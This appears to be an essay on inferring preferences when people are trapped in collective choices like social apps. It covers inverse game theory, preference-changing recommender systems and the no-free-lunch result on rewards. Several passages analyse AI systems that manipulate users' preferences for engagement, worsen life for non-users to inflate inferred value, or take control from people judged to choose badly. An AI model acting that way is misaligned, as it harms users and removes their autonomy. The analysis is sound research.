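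The noise does let an observer infer the size of the difference from how often Ana takes an evening off. If she never slipped, she would open the app every evening, and the observer would learn only that the difference is above zero. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove a similar advantage for games in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

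*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. But the rewards in the trap and the telephone-like app differ by 5 only when Ben uses the app, which reverses the order of "both use" and "nobody uses". This ambiguity therefore matters, although researchers often regard ambiguity of this sort as harmless.

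Whether this matters depends on what the system does. An assistant that decides when to show Ana her messages needs only the difference between her payoffs, because Ben will be on the app whatever the assistant does. A system that runs the feed for the whole campus can change what Ben does and what it is like to be off the app, so it needs the payoffs themselves.

### Maximising the inferred value

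Suppose the system running the feed can make one of three changes and picks the one that most increases the value it infers from Ana's use.

| Change | Ana's payoff if she uses the app | Ana's payoff if she stays off | Inferred value | Chance that she uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −5 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Show better posts | −1 | −5 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Hide posts from non-users | −2 | −8 | 6 | 99.8% |
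| Open posts to everyone | −2 | −3 | 1 | 73.1% |

The system hides the posts. Ana's individual surplus rises from 3 to 6, while her welfare as a user stays at −2 and the welfare of anyone who still stays off drops to −8. Opening the posts to everyone ranks last, although it would leave users no worse off and make non-users better off by 2. A program that tries many designs and keeps the ones people use most could reach this result without anyone intending it.

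Companies have the same incentive to make non-use worse, even without AI. Bursztyn and colleagues give the examples of TikTok, which hides video comments from people without accounts, and X, which doesn't show them full threads. These features may also have other purposes, and the examples don't show that either company chose them to make non-use worse.

Someone who switches to an iPhone so that her messages stop appearing in green bubbles on other people's iPhones adds one sale, just like someone who switches for the camera. A system that inferred value from sales would therefore count the green bubbles as an improvement to the iPhone, even though most users in the student survey wanted them gone.

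### If the preferences are sound

On the failed-aggregation view, the learner can still trust Ana's choices but has to model them as moves in a game. Otherwise it gets even her conditional preferences wrong. Suppose it watches her for equal numbers of evenings in term, when Ben is on the app, and in the holidays, when he isn't. She uses the app on 95% of term evenings and 27% of holiday evenings, or 61% overall. A learner that ignores Ben concludes that using the app is always better for her by about 0.45, when in fact it is better by 3 in term and worse by 1 in the holidays.

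Inverse game theory is the study of which payoffs could have produced the behaviour of people who respond to each other. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) sets out a version with two players and two actions each. Each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and the learner looks for weights that would make the observed actions an equilibrium. We can write Ana's payoffs this way:

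payoff = w₁ (if Ana uses) + w₂ (if both use) + w₃ (if only Ben uses)

Her choices when Ben is off the app show that w₁ is −1. Her choices when he is on it show that w₁ + w₂ − w₃ is 3, so w₂ − w₃ is 4. Both the trap, with w₂ = −1 and w₃ = −5, and the telephone-like app, with w₂ = 4 and w₃ = 0, fit these choices. If an engineer leaves out the third feature, as economists often do, w₃ is set to zero and the learner infers with complete confidence that the app is telephone-like.

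The zero is less of a problem in settings such as online auctions. A bidder who loses an auction usually ends up about where she started, whoever wins, while a student who stays off an app that everyone else uses may end up worse off. According to *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025), economists have recently used inverse game theory mainly to infer what bidders in online auctions are willing to pay.

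*From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) cites a proof that joint actions alone can't in general reveal the true game, because different games can have the same equilibria. Its method therefore aims only to find a game with the same equilibria as the true one. By that standard, a learner that watched Ana and Ben would succeed whichever of the two apps it reported.

Newer work has improved the methods, but behaviour alone still doesn't reveal exactly what the players' payoffs are. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) analyses how much data a learner needs to find the whole set of payoffs that fit two players' behaviour. The set is large, since a game in which every payoff is zero fits any equilibrium. More data locate its edges more precisely but don't shrink it to a single point. The edges are also hard to locate when players take some actions very rarely,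 as on a campus where hardly anyone is ever off the app.

*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) drops the requirement that people are exactly in equilibrium. That would help on a real campus, where students are still joining and leaving. But somebody still has to choose the learner's features in advance, so an engineer can leave out the harm to non-users.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning extends the approach to people who interact over many steps. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that different equilibria of a game can have different values, whereas one person's best plans are all worth the same to her. For Ana, "both use" and "nobody uses" are equilibria with different values. So the learner can't assume that the equilibrium it observes is a good one.

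A learner that models the game and has seen Ana's choices at both levels of Ben's use can still predict whether the students would keep a pact to quit, but not whether they would want one.

For that, the learner has to ask about outcomes for everyone. Suppose it offers to shut the app down for both students, and Ana answers with the same noise as before. If the app is a trap, she prefers the shutdown by 2 and says yes with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. If the app is telephone-like, she prefers to keep it by 3 and says yes only 5% of the time. One yes should therefore raise the learner's probability that the app is a trap to 95% from 50%, where it had stayed through a thousand evenings of use.

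With that answer, the learner can fill in Ana's whole payoff table. With "nobody uses" set at zero, the shutdown question gives −2 for "both use". Her use of the app when Ben is on it then gives −5 for being left out, and her use when he is off it gives −1 for being the only user. However, the learner can infer only β times each payoff difference from her choices. If she answers an unfamiliar question more carelessly than she makes a daily choice, the learner will misjudge the relative sizes of the payoffs. Asking for prices in dollars helps because it puts all the answers on one scale.

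The system cannot learn how to combine the answers of students who disagree just by asking more questions. It will still use some rule, perhaps one that nobody chose deliberately. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that pooling many people's comparisons in the usual way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in each person's ranking. With two options, that is a majority vote, which would remove the app on the campus split 60 to 40 even though keeping it would produce the greater total gain.

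### If the preferences are mistaken

On the mistaken-preference view, the learner also needs a model of how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't get one from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. The learner sees only the result, p(R). If Ana opens the app every evening, all of these explanations fit:

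- She wants to use the app and chooses well.
- She wants to stay off and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference either way and opens the app regardless.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the learner may choose the planner freely. A system that knows nothing about the planner therefore can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

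Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the right explanation here by preferring the simplest one, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns the first explanation into the second and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of the three, because it has to include how strong each bias is. They give arguments for this but leave it as a conjecture, since nobody has a precise definition of a realistic account. In one experiment they cite to show how biases vary, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

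Watching Ana in more situations isn't enough to solve this problem, because each new choice has the same three explanations, and so does her answer about the shutdown. This makes the problem more fundamental than the one with the trap, where the learner was missing a particular choice and could learn it by asking about a shutdown.

The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that don't come from observing them. One could be that people are better judges of life without an app after a month off it. Kőszegi and Rabin's method of inferring beliefs from bets also relies on a normative assumption, that people prefer more money to less. Such assumptions can be weak and easy to accept. People make them all the time when they judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. So the theorem means that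 the designer has to supply and defend an assumption, but it doesn't show that mistakes are impossible to find.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed that the learner infer people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the learner is not guaranteed to find the right kinds of error unless something limits which kinds it considers.

### Users who scroll for longer than they want

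Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a specific model of error. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest hoped he would take it away. In their model, one part of the user thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform, while the other reacts to each post and may keep scrolling after the first part wants to stop.

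Say each post is worth v to the user while she is still interested, and the time it takes is worth W to her elsewhere. After each post, she is still interested with probability q. Once she has had enough, impulse carries her on to another post with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

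Here are some results when v is 2 and W is 1.

| q (still interested) | p (carried on by impulse) | Posts per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A visit of eight posts may be worth 8 to the user or nothing. As a platform raises p, making its posts harder to stop reading, her visits get longer until p passes 0.8, when she abruptly stops coming. So if the platform can change only p and looks for the longest visits, it settles at p = 0.8, where visits are worth nothing to her. This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy.

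Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence that could reveal the problem. A platform could survey users about whether longer visits leave them more satisfied. It could insert a suggested break and see how many people leave immediately. It could also count visitors and measure how long they stay, since longer visits by fewer people suggest that the content is moreish.

These checks help with impulsive scrolling, but they can miss a collective trap. The value of a visit is measured against W, the value of what the user could do elsewhere, and W falls when all her friends are on the platform. If W falls from 1 to 0.5, the value of the visit in the third row rises from 0 to 4, although the posts are the same. This value is again individual surplus, which rises here because the outside option gets worse. Counting visitors doesn't help either, because more people visit when it is worse to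 stay away. A platform could therefore correct for all its users' impulses and still mistake a trap for a benefit.

### Systems that change what people want

So far, the error has been in how users act on wants that stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can change what users want. The designer then has to decide which of a person's preferences should count, and many existing training methods build in an answer without anyone noticing.

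In the version where Ana grows attached to the app, "both use" is worth −2 a month to her in September. Suppose the feed can make her attached within two months, after which "both use" is worth +1 a month. A campus without the app is always worth 0 to her. The value of keeping the app for a year then depends on which of Ana's valuations the system uses.

| Preferences that count | Value of keeping the app for 12 months |
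|---|---|
| Ana's in each month as it comes | 2 × (−2) + 10 × 1 = +6 |
| Ana's in September | 12 × (−2) = −24 |
| Ana's at the end of the year | 12 × 1 = +12 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to the first row. If such a system plans more than six months ahead, it gains by making Ana attached. They prove that this holds quite generally when there are two possible sets of preferences and the change between them is irreversible. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person would be more satisfied on average after it than she could be before it. Planning only for the short term isn't a reliable fix, because clickbait brings immediate reward.

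Judging everything by Ana's preferences in September also causes problems, because the system will ignore anything important she learns about herself during the year. It may even push her to become someone who regrets the result. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

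Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Closing the app is worth +2 by Ana's September preferences and −1 by her later ones, so the system may not close it. The system also may not introduce the app on a campus that never had it.

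For a platform, though, "doing nothing" could mean that only Ana has no account or that nobody has the app. In the first case, she would be at −5, and giving her the app is an improvement by both her old and her new preferences. In the second, she would be at 0, and the app fails the test. The result therefore still depends on the choice of outside option, even though the rule was designed to avoid disputes about which preferences count.

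### Should a system aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They object that most methods treat a person's preferences as static and "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. Other people's influence may be only practical, as when someone follows a norm because it is convenient, or it may be part of what a person cares about, as when a parent wants a child to do well. A more elaborate utility function can include both kinds of influence, but a system can't use it to determine which influences are acceptable.

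They propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for instance, would be open about its uncertainty over what Ana wants, let her values change without manipulating them and respect the interests of others. One standard for a system that runs a feed might be that it never makes life worse for people who don't use it. That standard would rule out hiding posts from non-users, and the designers could adopt it without deciding whether Ana's preferences are sound.

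But somebody has to find out which standards people would agree on. Students who have lived with an app for years might think it normal to hide posts from outsiders, and the 40 who love an app may reject a standard that the other 60 want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still use people's judgments as data for learning the standards. A learner that inferred those judgments from people's daily use of an app would face the same gap as before, so their proposal still requires asking people, though about different things.

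### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a system observes Ana and Ben using the app every day. If it infers that their preferences are sound, it asks them both whether the app should be shut down and does what they say. If it infers that Ana is making a personal mistake, it blocks the app on her phone.

In the first case below, the students' preferences are sound. In the second, living among users has convinced both of them that life without the app is bleak. Each thinks that being the only one off the app would be worth −5, when it would really be worth −1, and that a campus without the app would be worth −3, when it would really be worth 0. They make the same daily choices in both cases. The table shows Ana's real payoff, which starts at −2.

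| | System asks both students | System blocks the app for Ana alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences are sound** | 0 | −5 |
| **Preferences are distorted** | −2 | −1 |

If the system mistakes the trap for a personal error, it removes Ana from the app and leaves everyone else on it, which takes her from −2 to −5. The opposite mistake leaves her where she was. She and Ben turn down the shutdown because they rate it at −3, which is worse than −2, so their answers to the question meant to reveal the trap reflect the distortion instead.

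With these numbers, the system should block the app only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the preferences are distorted. Other payoffs would change the threshold, but restricting one person generally calls for caution, because if she really would be excluded for leaving, blocking the app causes the harm she stayed on it to avoid.

The collective question fails here only because Ana is also wrong about life on a campus without the app. If she exaggerated only how bad it is to be left out, she would accept the shutdown and get 0 instead of the −1 she gets from the block.

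Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme version of the danger. A system designed to satisfy people's real preferences as fully as possible has a reason to take control away from them if it is sure they choose badly. Their model leaves out the value people put on running their own lives, which they acknowledge is its main problem. A designer who adopts the mistaken-preference view would have to add that value separately.

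### Questions that are informative under both views

The system can learn more by asking Ana about the shutdown both before and after a month when everyone on campus stays off the app. Here are the chances that she says yes under the same noisy-choice model, assuming she learns during the month what life without the app is like.

| | Yes before the break | Yes after the break |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap, and Ana sees it clearly** | 88% | 88% |
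| **Trap, but Ana expects life without the app to be bleak** | 27% | 88% |
| **Telephone-like app** | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the learner starts by giving each possibility an equal chance. If Ana says no before the break, the learner should give the telephone-like app 53% and the distorted trap 41%, which is too close to act on. A yes after the break would then raise the distorted trap to 81%, while a second no would raise the telephone-like app to 90%. If the app is telephone-like, a month without it leaves each student 3 worse off, so it makes sense to try the break on a small campus first.

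Before the system advises Ana to quit alone, it could test whether a paid month off lowers the payment she would accept to quit, or it could use her bets on how other students fared. If the payment she would accept doesn't fall, the system shouldn't give that advice.

A platform should also ask non-users whether a new design has made their lives worse. If the design hides posts from them, their answers could reveal the drop from −5 to −8, which appears in usage data only as greater demand. If non-users are wrong about what they are missing, the platform can look for the false belief instead of counting the extra demand as a benefit.

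All of these questions depend on someone's assumption that a later or better-informed answer is more reliable. A month off also influences what Ana wants. She could come to think less of the app just because she can't have it, so the system should ask again once the app has been back for a while. If the designers rewarded the system for getting a yes, or for getting a no, it would have an incentive to choose whichever kind of break produced that answer.
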